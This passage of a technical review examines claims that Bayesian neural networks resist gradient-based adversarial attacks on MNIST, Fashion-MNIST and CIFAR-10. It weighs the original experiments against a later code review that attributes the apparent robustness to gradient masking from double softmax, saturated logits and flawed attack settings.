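Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi and colleagues, measured both the size of BNNs' average loss gradient and their robustness to attacks that follow it. A BNN with a small average gradient can still be vulnerable, because FGSM ignores the gradient's size.

### Two problems in the plane

Carbone and colleagues used HMC to train BNNs on the half-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. They used 5,000 to 15,000 training points and hidden layers of 32 to 512 units, and took 250 posterior samples for each network. The average loss gradient moved towards zero as the training sets grew and the networks became wider.

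This agrees with the theorem, but cancellation is only one possible cause. More data and more units also lower the loss, which tends to shrink each network's loss gradient even without averaging. One has to compare the average gradient with the gradients of the individual networks to isolate the effect of cancellation.

Bortolussi and colleagues added a cleaner test, a regression problem in which all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The line is a linear subspace, as their proof requires, and its only normal direction is proportional to $(1, -1)$. With 512 hidden units, HMC and an observation noise of 0.4, the average gradient in that direction was 0.013. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) training, it was 0.123, more than nine times as large.

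The reflection argument in the previous section implies that the exact posterior average is zero here at any width, provided the prior gives all first-layer weights the same variance. If so, the remaining 0.013 comes from the limited number of samples or imperfect sampling, and wider networks would not remove it. The experiment is good evidence that HMC produces the cancellation where the theory predicts it. Images are a harder case because nobody knows the shape of their data manifold.

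### Average gradients on images

For images, Carbone and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing in the same format. On each dataset, they trained one BNN with HMC, using two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and another with VI, using three hidden layers of 512. The HMC networks correctly classified about 95% of the MNIST test images and 89% of the Fashion-MNIST test images, and the VI networks about 95% and 92%. The appendix lists the VI networks as convolutional, but the main text reports almost a million weights, which fits a fully connected network of the stated size.

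Carbone and colleagues then computed the loss gradient for each of 1,000 test images per dataset, averaged over a growing number of posterior samples. Each gradient has one component per pixel, so every setting yields 784,000 components. The components were large for single networks, shrank quickly as the number of samples rose, and settled close to zero at about 100 samples. They shrank somewhat more slowly with VI than with HMC, as expected, since VI approximates the posterior less well. The researchers attributed the remaining spread to the gap between their networks and the limiting case.

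Much of this shrinkage would occur whether or not the true average is zero. Suppose that one component of the gradient has mean $\mu$ over the posterior and varies between networks with standard deviation $s$. Its average over $n$ independent samples then has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\mu^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

When $n$ is small, the second term dominates and the average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. It levels off only as it approaches $\mu$. With $s = 1$, the typical size falls from 1 for a single network to 0.32 with ten samples and 0.10 with 100 if $\mu = 0$, or to 0.32 and 0.11 if $\mu = 0.05$. These two cases look the same on a plot scaled to fit the gradients of single networks.

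With $\mu = 0.05$ and 100 samples, the average gradient has the correct sign about 69% of the time. In the earlier 784-pixel linear model, an attack with that share of correct signs moves the output by about 3.0, compared with 7.84 for perfect signs and about 0.28 for random ones. With 250 samples, the share rises to about 79%. Taking more samples makes the measured gradient smaller but the attack stronger.

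The levelling-off at about 100 samples is hard to interpret for the same reason. Pure noise would keep shrinking, by another 37% between 100 and 250 samples, so a real plateau would suggest a small but nonzero mean gradient. One could distinguish noise from a nonzero mean by drawing two independent sets of posterior samples, averaging the gradient over each, and taking the inner product of the averages. The noise in the two sets is independent and cancels on average, so the inner product estimates the squared length of the true mean gradient. For HMC, the two sets should come from separate chains, because successive samples in one chain depend on each other.

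### The attack results of 2020

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images from each dataset with FGSM and PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and averaged each gradient over 250 posterior samples. As a baseline they used a random attack, which moves every pixel by 0.1 up or down with equal probability. The BNNs kept the following accuracies:

| Dataset and method | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
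| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues concluded that the vanishing gradient had made FGSM and PGD ineffective.

If the average gradient is zero apart from sampling noise, its signs are random, so the theory predicts that FGSM should do exactly as much damage as the random attack. Carbone and colleagues made this prediction in the first version of the paper. The results for VI on MNIST and for HMC on Fashion-MNIST are compatible with it, since with 500 images a difference of two to four points could be chance. The other two rows are not compatible with it, because PGD left the BNN 12 and 17 points more accurate than random noise did.

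Something other than cancellation must have contributed to those two results. Many components of the gradient may have been exactly zero, for instance because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The attacked images would then have stayed closer to the originals than the randomly perturbed ones did. In the Fashion-MNIST result for VI, the single step of FGSM also did more damage than the repeated steps of PGD, which Athalye and colleagues list among the warning signs of gradient masking. Feng and colleagues later obtained far lower accuracies when they re-ran the experiments with corrected code.

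The first version of the 2020 paper had plots in place of this table. They show the softmax difference, which is the largest change in any class probability of the predictive mean, averaged over the test images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_c \big|\bar f_c(x_j) - \bar f_c(\tilde x_j)\big|,$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is the attacked version of image $x_j$ and $c$ runs over the classes. If an attack lowers the probability of "7" from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other class changes by more, that image contributes 0.5.

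These plots, unlike the table, compare two versions of the attack. In one, the defender drew new networks from the posterior after the attacker had finished. In the other, called fixed, the defender predicted with the same networks the attacker had used. Fixed attacks were highly effective against one network, as they are against any ordinary network, but with 50 and then 100 networks their effect fell rapidly towards that of random noise. In a fixed attack, the attacker knows exactly which networks will make the prediction, so the defender's randomness cannot explain the BNN's resistance. Either the averaged prediction really is harder to change, or its gradient poorly indicates how to change it.

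### The revised attack results

An early version of the preprint by Bortolussi and colleagues repeats the 2020 table and adds a control. They used SGD to train the same network, both on its own and as a deep ensemble, which averages several independently trained networks. FGSM and PGD worked against both. They concluded that averaging alone is not enough to make a model robust. However, deep ensembles usually have only a handful of members, while the Bayesian models averaged 250 networks, so some of the difference could be due to the number of networks averaged.

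In the latest version, Bortolussi and colleagues changed the table, dropping the random attack and adding clean accuracies, networks trained with SGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), another iterative gradient-based method. Every network has one hidden layer of 512 units. The perturbation budget is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, PGD takes 15 steps, and each gradient is an average over 50 posterior samples.

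| Dataset and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SGD | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

PGD lowered the accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST by only 5.0 percentage points, compared with 46.6 for VI and 65.0 for SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 18.9, 28.1 and 48.1 points, respectively. This order fits the theory, in which protection depends on how well the samples represent the true posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues report that the three methods ranked in the same order under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from queries.

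The new figures are much lower than the old ones. At the same budget on MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 97.0% to 86.4% for HMC and from 93.8% to 50.8% for VI. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 82.6% to 63.9% for HMC and from 91.6% to 58.1% for VI, even though the attacker had only half the budget in the later experiments. Both papers' hyperparameter lists give the same architecture for the HMC network on MNIST, but different sampler settings. The attacker averaged over fewer samples in the later experiments, but this makes the gradient noisier and should weaken the attack, so it does not explain the drop.

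The later measurements are more credible because PGD and CW lower accuracy more than FGSM in every row, as stronger attacks should, and the clean accuracies show how large each drop is. They support a much weaker claim for VI than the 2020 table did, since half the digits are now misclassified under attack, so the case for strong protection depends on the HMC results.

Even there, clean accuracy confounds the comparison with SGD. On both datasets, the most robust method has the lowest accuracy on clean images, and the least robust has the highest. The HMC network misclassifies 8.6% of unaltered digits, more than five times as many as the SGD network. A model that fits the data less closely may also change more gradually as the input changes, which would protect it without any cancellation. A useful control would be an ordinary network regularised, or stopped early, until its clean accuracy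 is also about 91%. The attack was also fairly mild, with 15 steps and a third of the budget that Feng and colleagues used on MNIST.

### More than a thousand networks

Ordinary networks often become easier to attack as they become more accurate. To see whether BNNs do the same, Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 of them with HMC and VI on both datasets. They varied the width, the depth from one to three hidden layers, the activation function and the training settings. They attacked each network with FGSM and scored its robustness as one minus the softmax difference. They also trained the same architectures with SGD for comparison.

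The SGD networks showed the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Among the HMC networks, however, the more accurate ones were also more robust on both datasets, and robustness increased with width. One would expect this if larger and better-fitted BNNs come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

The first version of the 2020 paper reports that, with VI, accuracy and robustness were positively related on MNIST but negatively related on Fashion-MNIST. In the latest version of the later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues describe the relation for VI as negative, though weaker than for SGD, and say that width helped less clearly than it did with HMC. They suggest that VI often underestimates uncertainty. If the fitted distribution is too narrow, the sampled networks are nearly identical, and their average behaves like a single ordinary network.

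The softmax difference favours models with low confidence. A classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 whatever the input gets a perfect robustness score despite being useless. This bias could explain part of the trade-off among SGD networks, because inaccurate networks tend to be less confident. It also makes the HMC trend more impressive, since it should push accurate HMC networks towards lower robustness scores.

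The HMC trend could also come from failed sampling, which could produce low accuracy and low robustness together. The settings in the 2020 grid include step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01 and 10 to 20 steps per iteration, so the distance the simulated particle can cover in one iteration varies by a factor of about 200. A chain with the smallest steps barely moves. Its samples will be inaccurate because it has not reached the well-fitting weights, and they will be nearly identical, so averaging them cancels little. One could test this explanation by plotting only chains that pass a convergence check.

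Readers also can't use the plots to compare how robust the methods are, because the researchers used a different attack strength for HMC, VI and SGD, chosen according to how robust each method was on average. Only the trend within each method is informative.

### Results from other groups

Other researchers had reported robust BNNs before the theorem appeared. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) found that adversarial examples for BNNs trained with HMC tend to have high uncertainty. According to Carbone and colleagues, the study also found that the bootstrap gave no protection, which is consistent with their own argument against it. High uncertainty is a weaker property than high accuracy under attack, because an uncertain prediction can still be wrong.

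Bortolussi and colleagues cite two 2021 studies as evidence that BNNs resist gradient-based attacks better than ordinary networks: *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, by Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, by Pang, Cheng and colleagues. The second extends the observation to relatively large convolutional networks, for which HMC is rarely computationally feasible. Neither study explains the robustness theoretically.

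More recently, Manchingal (2025), in the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, compared a BNN with several other classifiers in tests that included FGSM and PGD attacks. The thesis mainly evaluates a new type of network that assigns belief to sets of classes, and Manchingal claims it is more robust than traditional approaches. The BNN is a baseline, so the comparison lends little support to the idea that Bayesian averaging gives special protection.

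## The case that the robustness is gradient masking

Other researchers attacked BNNs and found no special resistance. Feng and colleagues make the most detailed case. They corrected the code behind the published results and broke the same kinds of network with ordinary PGD. Two earlier studies had already raised doubts.

### Two forerunners

In *Adv-BNN* (2018), Xuanqing Liu and three co-authors combined a BNN with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. On three datasets of colour photographs, they reported significantly better robustness than with ordinary adversarial training. They attacked the network with a version of PGD that draws one new set of weights at every step.

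Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, objected that the gradient from a single draw of the weights can point in an unrepresentative direction. He attacked the published network for STL-10, one of the three datasets, using 150 steps and averaging the gradient over many draws at each step. Averaging lowered the BNN's robust accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at a budget of 0.035, and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. An ordinary network with adversarial training, whose training settings Zimmermann had improved, scored 30.6% and 10.8%. The BNN no longer had an advantage under attack, although it still classified more unaltered images correctly (59.9%, against 53.9%). When he retrained the BNN on examples from the averaged attack, it reached 31.2% and 13.4%, a lead he considered small enough to come from the choice of hyperparameters.

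A year later, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, took it as established that attackers can break BNNs by averaging gradients over several posterior samples. They were more concerned about how much computation this takes. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, but a defender who wants to compare many models has to compute gradients for the extra samples every time.

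Carbone and colleagues averaged over 250 samples, so this objection does not apply to them. A result by Arno Blaas, who had worked with members of their group on the robustness of Gaussian processes, is more relevant. According to Feng and colleagues, his 2021 Oxford thesis was the first work to report negative evidence about the robustness of BNNs. Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and observed no difference. Feng and colleagues summarize this result in one sentence, without giving the budget or the attack, so their summary is weak evidence on its own.

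Feng and colleagues also describe a study of priors by Blaas and Stephen Roberts, who used VI on a three-layer network. With a narrow prior, the output changed slowly with the input, which made the network more robust but left it unable to fit the data. A wide prior had the opposite effect. Later results from Bortolussi and colleagues fit this pattern, because their most robust networks were also the least accurate on clean images.

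### Which papers the critics checked

In a 2024 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Feng and colleagues set out to examine every paper that claimed robustness for BNNs and had public code, except those that others had already refuted. Three of these papers concern accuracy under attack: one by Carbone and colleagues, one by Bortolussi and colleagues, and one by Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021). The last, *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, proposes a more robust kind of BNN. Bortolussi and colleagues also cite 2021 studies led by Uchendu and Pang in support of their claims, but these came without code, so nobody outside those groups can check their attacks in the same way.

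The errors concern the last stage of a classifier. The network gives each class $k$ a raw score, or logit, $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The attacker needs both a loss that depends on the BNN's average of these probabilities and a gradient that the computer can calculate accurately. Feng and colleagues found problems with the loss and the gradient.

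### Average loss and predictive loss

Carbone and colleagues explicitly define the attacker's goal as finding the point within the budget where the networks' average loss is highest, so they chose the average-loss gradient deliberately. Feng and colleagues consider average loss the wrong objective because a BNN's answer depends on the average of the networks' probabilities.

Write $L_i = -\log p_i$ for the loss of network $i$, where $p_i$ is the probability it gives the true class. The chain rule gives $\nabla_x p_i = -p_i \nabla_x L_i$. Substituting this into the predictive-loss gradient gives

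$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar p) \;=\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x p_i}{\bar p} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x L_i .$$

The predictive-loss gradient is therefore a weighted mean of the networks' loss gradients, with each network weighted in proportion to the probability it gives the true class. The average-loss gradient weights every network equally, by $1/n$. The two gradients are equal when all the networks give the true class the same probability, but they can point in opposite directions when the networks disagree.

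Jensen's inequality shows why the average loss is the weaker target. The function $-\log$ is convex, so

$$-\log \bar p \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i -\log p_i .$$

With two classes, the BNN answers wrongly once its predictive loss exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An attacker can push the networks' average loss above this value without causing an error, because a single confidently wrong network can make the average large by itself. For example, a network that assigns the correct class a probability of $p_i = 10^{-6}$ has a loss of 13.8.

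An example with three networks, which comes from neither side of the dispute, shows how the average-loss gradient can mislead an attacker. The input has one coordinate, and there are two classes, one of which is the true class. The other class always has a logit of zero. In two of the networks, the true class has a logit of 2, which rises by 1 for every unit the attacker adds to the input. In the third, it has a logit of $-4$, which falls by 1 per unit. The networks give the true class probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.02, so the predictive mean is 0.59 and the BNN classifies the input correctly.

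The slopes of the three losses are $-0.12$, $-0.12$ and $+0.98$. Their plain average is $+0.25$, so an attacker who follows the average loss increases the input. With the weights from the formula above, about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.010, the slope of the predictive loss is $-0.11$, and the attacker should decrease it. A step of 1.5 in each direction gives the following results:

| | Start | Average-loss step (+1.5) | Predictive-loss step (−1.5) |
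|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Average loss | 1.42 | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| Predictive loss | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The average-loss attack raises the average loss, but it makes the BNN more confident in the right answer. It uses the whole step to increase the loss of the network that was already wrong. A step in the opposite direction changes the BNN's answer, even though the average loss falls and no single network changes its prediction.

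On clean digits, most sampled networks agree, so the two gradients start out similar. They diverge as the attack proceeds and some networks start to give the wrong answer.

Jensen's inequality compares the values of the two losses, not their gradients, so it does not prove that an average-loss attack will fail on a given image. Zimmermann's attack also averaged loss gradients, yet it removed most of the accuracy that Adv-BNN had kept at the larger budget. A predictive-loss attack might have lowered the accuracy he measured even further.

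It is also unclear whether all of the 2020 code averaged losses. The FGSM routine that Feng and colleagues reprint passes the number of samples to the network in one call and applies the loss to the output. If that call averages the probabilities, the routine already uses the loss of the average. They do not reprint the function that would show whether it does.

### Two softmaxes in a row

Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax as part of the loss. A BNN outputs probabilities because it has to average its predictions after the softmax. If a programmer passes these probabilities to the standard loss, the software treats them as logits and applies the softmax again. Feng and colleagues found this double softmax in every codebase they examined.

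With ten classes, the second softmax flattens the loss. If the BNN gives the true class probability 1 and the other nine 0, the second softmax turns the 1 into $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$, so the loss is 1.46 instead of 0. If the BNN gives a wrong class probability 1, the true class gets $1/(e+9) \approx 0.085$, and the loss is 2.46 instead of infinity. All other predictions give losses in between.

Feng and colleagues argue that the flattening weakens the attack. It could weaken an attack that uses the size of the gradient or stops once the loss is high enough, but FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. With two classes, the flattened loss still falls whenever the predictive mean for the true class rises, so in exact arithmetic its gradient has the same signs as the correct one. With ten classes, this is slightly more complicated because the flattened loss also depends on how the remaining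 probability is divided among the wrong classes.

In some cases, the double softmax offsets the harm from averaging losses. For two classes, it keeps the magnitude of the slope of each network's loss with respect to $p_i$ between 0.54 and 1.46, so a confidently wrong network can no longer dominate the average. In the three-network example, the average of the flattened losses has a slope of $-0.04$, and the attacker now moves in the right direction.

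Double softmax alone therefore cannot explain why PGD left a BNN with 97% accuracy. The same group's FGSM and PGD attacks worked against ordinary networks and deep ensembles, which suggests that the main problem was specific to the BNNs.

### Gradients that round to zero

Feng and colleagues found that the BNNs in these experiments tended to have very large logits, which can cause rounding errors in the softmax. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero. If one logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the softmax returns exactly 1 for that class and exactly 0 for the rest.

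The gradient then disappears as well. The derivative of one probability with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = p_k(\delta_{kj} - p_j),$$

where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k = j$ and 0 otherwise. When every probability is 0 or 1, all these derivatives are exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then leave the image as it was.

In a BNN made of such saturated networks, each network in effect casts one vote. If 180 of 250 networks choose "7" with probability 1, the predictive mean for "7" is 0.72, and a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes. The output is therefore constant almost everywhere, as it is when a defender rounds the probabilities of a vulnerable classifier. Athalye and colleagues would count this as a case of shattered gradients, because the flatness comes from the arithmetic and is not evidence about whether adversarial examples exist.

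To get around the problem, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. A gap of 200 between two logits becomes a gap of 2, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, which give a useful gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the original network, without the division. They used the rescaling only to find the adversarial examples, so it could not have made the original network easier to fool.

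Saturation fits the 2020 results for HMC on MNIST well. Carbone and colleagues reported accuracies of 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, and Feng and colleagues measured 95.89% on clean images for the same type of network. With 500 test images, chance alone produces differences of about one point, so these are the accuracies we would expect if the attacks had left nearly all the images unchanged.

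But the networks cannot all have been saturated on every image, because in the 2020 experiments single sampled networks had large gradients and attacks on one fixed network worked. Feng and colleagues describe zero gradients only for "a large fraction of samples", and they don't give a number.

One could measure how much of the effect was due to saturation by counting the exact zeros in each network's gradient before averaging, or by correcting the errors one at a time. Feng and colleagues corrected the errors together, so we cannot tell from their figures how much each one contributed.

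### Attacks on one sampled network

Zhang and colleagues accepted earlier findings that BNNs are naturally more robust than ordinary networks, but they considered this protection limited in practice and proposed a penalty to strengthen it during training. The penalty acts on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If $W$ is the random weight matrix of a layer with activation function $\phi$, they prove that a perturbation $\xi$ of its input changes its output by a limited amount on average:

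$$\mathbb{E}_W\big\|\phi(W(x+\xi)+b) - \phi(Wx+b)\big\| \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\;\mathbb{E}\|W\|_2\;\|\xi\| .$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is at most 1 for common choices. Estimating the expected norm directly is slow, so they penalise an upper bound on it instead. This cut training time from about 1,655 to 411 seconds per pass through the data.

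Their largest gain was on MNIST with a fully connected network and a budget of 0.16. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 8.97% to 43.69%, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.20% to 9.54%.

Feng and colleagues found two errors in this code besides the double softmax. The attack used the gradient of one randomly chosen network, the weakness Zimmermann had identified in 2019. The step size in the PGD code was also far too large for the budget of 0.16. The text of their paper gives it as 10,000, and the code they reprint gives it as 100,000.

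With a step this large, PGD loses its advantage over FGSM. Each update pushes every pixel's perturbation far outside the budget, and the projection clips it to $+0.16$ or $-0.16$, depending only on the sign of the latest gradient. After 15 steps, the perturbation therefore depends only on the final gradient, which comes from a single random network, and the attack has accumulated nothing from the previous 14.

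Feng and colleagues averaged the probabilities of 20 sampled networks and set the step size to a tenth of the budget. With these settings, the regularised network's accuracy at a budget of 0.16 fell from 44.23% to 24.04% under FGSM and from 11.38% to 4.22% under PGD. (Their table labels the corrected row 0.10, but the appendix specifies 0.16.) At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy under PGD fell from 3.64% to 0.04%.

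They conclude that the penalty does not significantly improve robustness. The regularised network looks weak in the corrected figures, but the table has no corrected result for a network without the penalty, so the penalty could still give a small relative benefit at modest budgets.

### The 2020 networks under a corrected attack

For the networks of Carbone and colleagues, Feng and colleagues used the loss of the averaged prediction, removed the extra softmax and rescaled the logits. The results on MNIST were very different from the published ones:

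| Method | Evaluation | Budget | PGD steps | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | As reported in 2020 | 0.1 | 15 | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC | Corrected | 0.3 | 40 | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| VI | As reported in 2020 | 0.1 | 15 | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| VI | Corrected | 0.3 | 40 | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues allowed three times the change per pixel and more than twice as many steps as the 2020 paper, but their table puts the two sets of results side by side without mentioning this. The larger per-pixel limit may come from the code, since the FGSM routine they reprint defaults to 0.3, whereas the 2020 paper gives 0.1.

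The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore reflects both the corrections and a much larger attack budget, 0.3 instead of 0.1. The corrected figures show that these BNNs are not robust at 0.3, the standard budget for MNIST, but Carbone and colleagues had reported no accuracies at that budget. Testing the published 97.0% would require running the corrected attack on the same network at 0.1, which Feng and colleagues do not report doing.

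They used a large budget to see whether the model could be broken. They advise evaluators to do the same and, if the model breaks, to check for masked gradients. If the attack still fails, they suggest attacking a deterministic network with weights taken from the posterior, or several fixed samples. The corrected attack also behaves as a sound attack should, with PGD doing far more damage than FGSM. The difference is clearest for VI, where FGSM's single step leaves half the digits correctly classified and PGD's repeated steps leave almost none.

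The 2020 table contains evidence of masking at the original budget that does not depend on the critics' measurements. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused the HMC network to misclassify 15% of the MNIST digits, while PGD caused it to misclassify 3%. If both attacks used the same 500 images, PGD missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 12% of the images, which meets the definition of gradient masking. The same calculation gives at least 17% for VI on Fashion-MNIST. However, this shows only that the published robustness figures were too high. The HMC network withstood noise on 85% of the digits and might still withstand a good attack on most of them.

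Zhang and colleagues found that, without their penalty, a fully connected BNN trained with VI kept 19.18% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues had reported 91.6% for VI with the same dataset, budget and number of steps. The networks differed, but the attack used by Zhang and colleagues had errors that should have made it weaker. These figures were in print in 2021, three years before the code review, and already showed that a BNN trained with VI can be highly vulnerable, though they are not evidence about HMC.

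### New networks and deterministic baselines

Feng and colleagues also trained new BNNs so that the result would not depend on the older networks. They compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI and function-space VI. Function-space VI is a newer method that defines the optimisation in terms of the functions the network computes instead of its weights, and it tends to give better uncertainty estimates. The architectures were a small four-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, a common image-recognition architecture with many more weights. Each PGD attack took 40 steps and averaged the probabilities from 10 posterior samples at each step. The BNN then classified the resulting image with 100 samples.

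The results for the small network were as follows, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST:

| Method | MNIST clean | MNIST FGSM | MNIST PGD | Fashion clean | Fashion FGSM | Fashion PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Mean-field VI | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
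| Function-space VI | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
| Deterministic | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

All five networks collapsed under PGD. The deterministic network, which has one fixed set of weights, kept slightly more accuracy than any of the BNNs on both datasets. The differences are too small to show that Bayesian averaging does harm, but the BNNs showed none of the large advantage that the 2020 experiments suggested. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same budget as in 2020, HMC kept 6.73% accuracy, whereas Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6%. This is the closest match in budget between the two sides for HMC, though the architecture and the number of attack steps differed.

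This comparison with ordinary networks is also fairer than the one by Bortolussi and colleagues, because all the networks here are almost equally accurate on clean images. A poor fit to the data therefore cannot be mistaken for robustness.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the BNNs look more robust than the deterministic network under FGSM, a weak attack, but this advantage disappears under PGD, a stronger one. Under FGSM, the ResNet-18 with function-space VI kept 43.85% accuracy, the one with mean-field VI 37.17%, and the deterministic one about 24%. Under PGD, the BNNs kept between 4.23% and 5.25%, and the deterministic network about 5%. Feng and colleagues did not run HMC on CIFAR-10 because it does not scale to networks of that size.

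One entry in their results looks like a copying error. On MNIST, the dropout version of ResNet-18 has exactly the same FGSM accuracy as the small network, and its PGD accuracy is 5.20%, compared with 0.52% for the small network. Neither value would change the conclusion.

PGD used only 10 sampled networks per step, yet it made nearly all of the 100 networks' averaged predictions wrong. If the networks' gradients had cancelled almost completely, an average over 10 of them would have been mostly noise, and 40 noisy steps would have done little better than a random perturbation. The sampled networks must therefore have shared much of their vulnerability. This may be true of networks across the whole posterior, or the samples may have come from only a small part of it.

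The HMC chain was short. Feng and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. Each sample took 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001. If the momenta come from a standard Gaussian, as is usual, a weight typically moves by about 0.02 per sample, so the chain had little chance to move far from its starting point. The appendix also gives an accuracy of about 96% for this set-up, but the main results give 99.26%. The experiment shows that a BNN trained with HMC in practice can be as fragile as an ordinary network, but it is weaker evidence about the exact posterior, to which the theory applies.

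The standard budgets can also miss moderate robustness. Feng and colleagues chose them partly because ordinary models fail completely there, so any network with moderate extra protection would also score near zero. However, they tested smaller budgets too and saw no marked advantage for BNNs.

### Concessions and replies

Feng and colleagues call the theory behind the 2020 experiments correct and do not contest its analysis of the infinite limit. They object that the theorem does not seem to account for what the experiments measured. The theorem describes gradients that cancel when averaged across networks, so it cannot explain gradients that are zero in each network because of rounding. They also accept that results might differ for other datasets or architectures, and for larger networks trained with HMC, since their own HMC tests covered only a network with about 100,000 weights.

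Feng and colleagues found some of the same errors in a 2021 paper by Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti and others. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the 2020 study. The 2021 paper trains BNNs for certified robustness and reports 40% accuracy under attack for HMC on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues put the figure at around 6% after removing the double softmax and the averaged loss gradients. This is close to the 6.73% for their own HMC network, and they do not say whether they re-ran the original one.

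The journal article by Bortolussi and colleagues went online on 22 April 2024, days before the critics released their preprint, so it could not include a response to them. Searches found no later reply from the 2020 authors. They also did not find the journal's public reviews of the critics' paper, which might show whether the referees questioned the difference in budgets.

Feng and colleagues' code review does not directly cover an important later result from Bortolussi and colleagues, whose HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.1. All the attack code that the review reprints comes from a copy of the repository that accompanied the 2020 paper, and Bortolussi and colleagues point readers to a different repository. The attacks in the later experiments did work against ordinary networks and, to a lesser extent, against networks trained with VI. Saturation could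 still have protected the HMC network if its logits were larger than those of the other networks, and measuring the logits would quickly show whether they were.

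## Whether the theorem's assumptions hold for trained networks

Whether the theorem could explain the robustness of any trained network depends on its assumptions, and the 2020 argument and the later Gaussian-process proof make different ones:

| | 2020 argument | Gaussian-process proof |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Unlimited, trained by gradient descent | Unlimited, with a prior scaled to the width |
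| Data | Unlimited | Any amount |
| Loss on the data manifold | Zero everywhere | No condition |
| Shape of the manifold | Smooth | Linear subspace |
| Prior | "Uninformative" | Independent Gaussian weights |
| Average | Over the exact posterior | Over the exact posterior |
| Gradient that vanishes | All of it | The normal part |

### Two kinds of infinite width

The convergence results behind the 2020 argument treat a network's output as an average over its $n$ hidden units, which multiplies the sum over units by $1/n$. In the Gaussian-process limit, the factor is effectively $1/\sqrt{n}$. Because a sum of $n$ random terms of size one is about $\sqrt{n}$, the factor $1/n$ makes an untrained network's output shrink to zero as the width grows, and training has to change every unit noticeably to produce a useful function. With $1/\sqrt{n}$, the untrained output has size one and tiny coordinated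 changes in the units are enough to fit the data, so the units hardly adapt to the images and the prior fixes the kernel before any data arrive. A result about one limit therefore does not carry over to the other.

The 2020 argument must also connect gradient descent to Bayesian inference. The borrowed results show that gradient descent can reach zero loss, but a posterior also contains networks that fit less well. Carbone and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a "fully trained" BNN as an ensemble of networks at full convergence. Bortolussi and colleagues describe gradient descent in this limit as converging to a unique distribution over weights. Taken literally, that would undermine the cancellation. The distribution of units determines the network's output at every input, so all the trained networks would agree away from the data too, and none would have an opposite slope to cancel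 another's.

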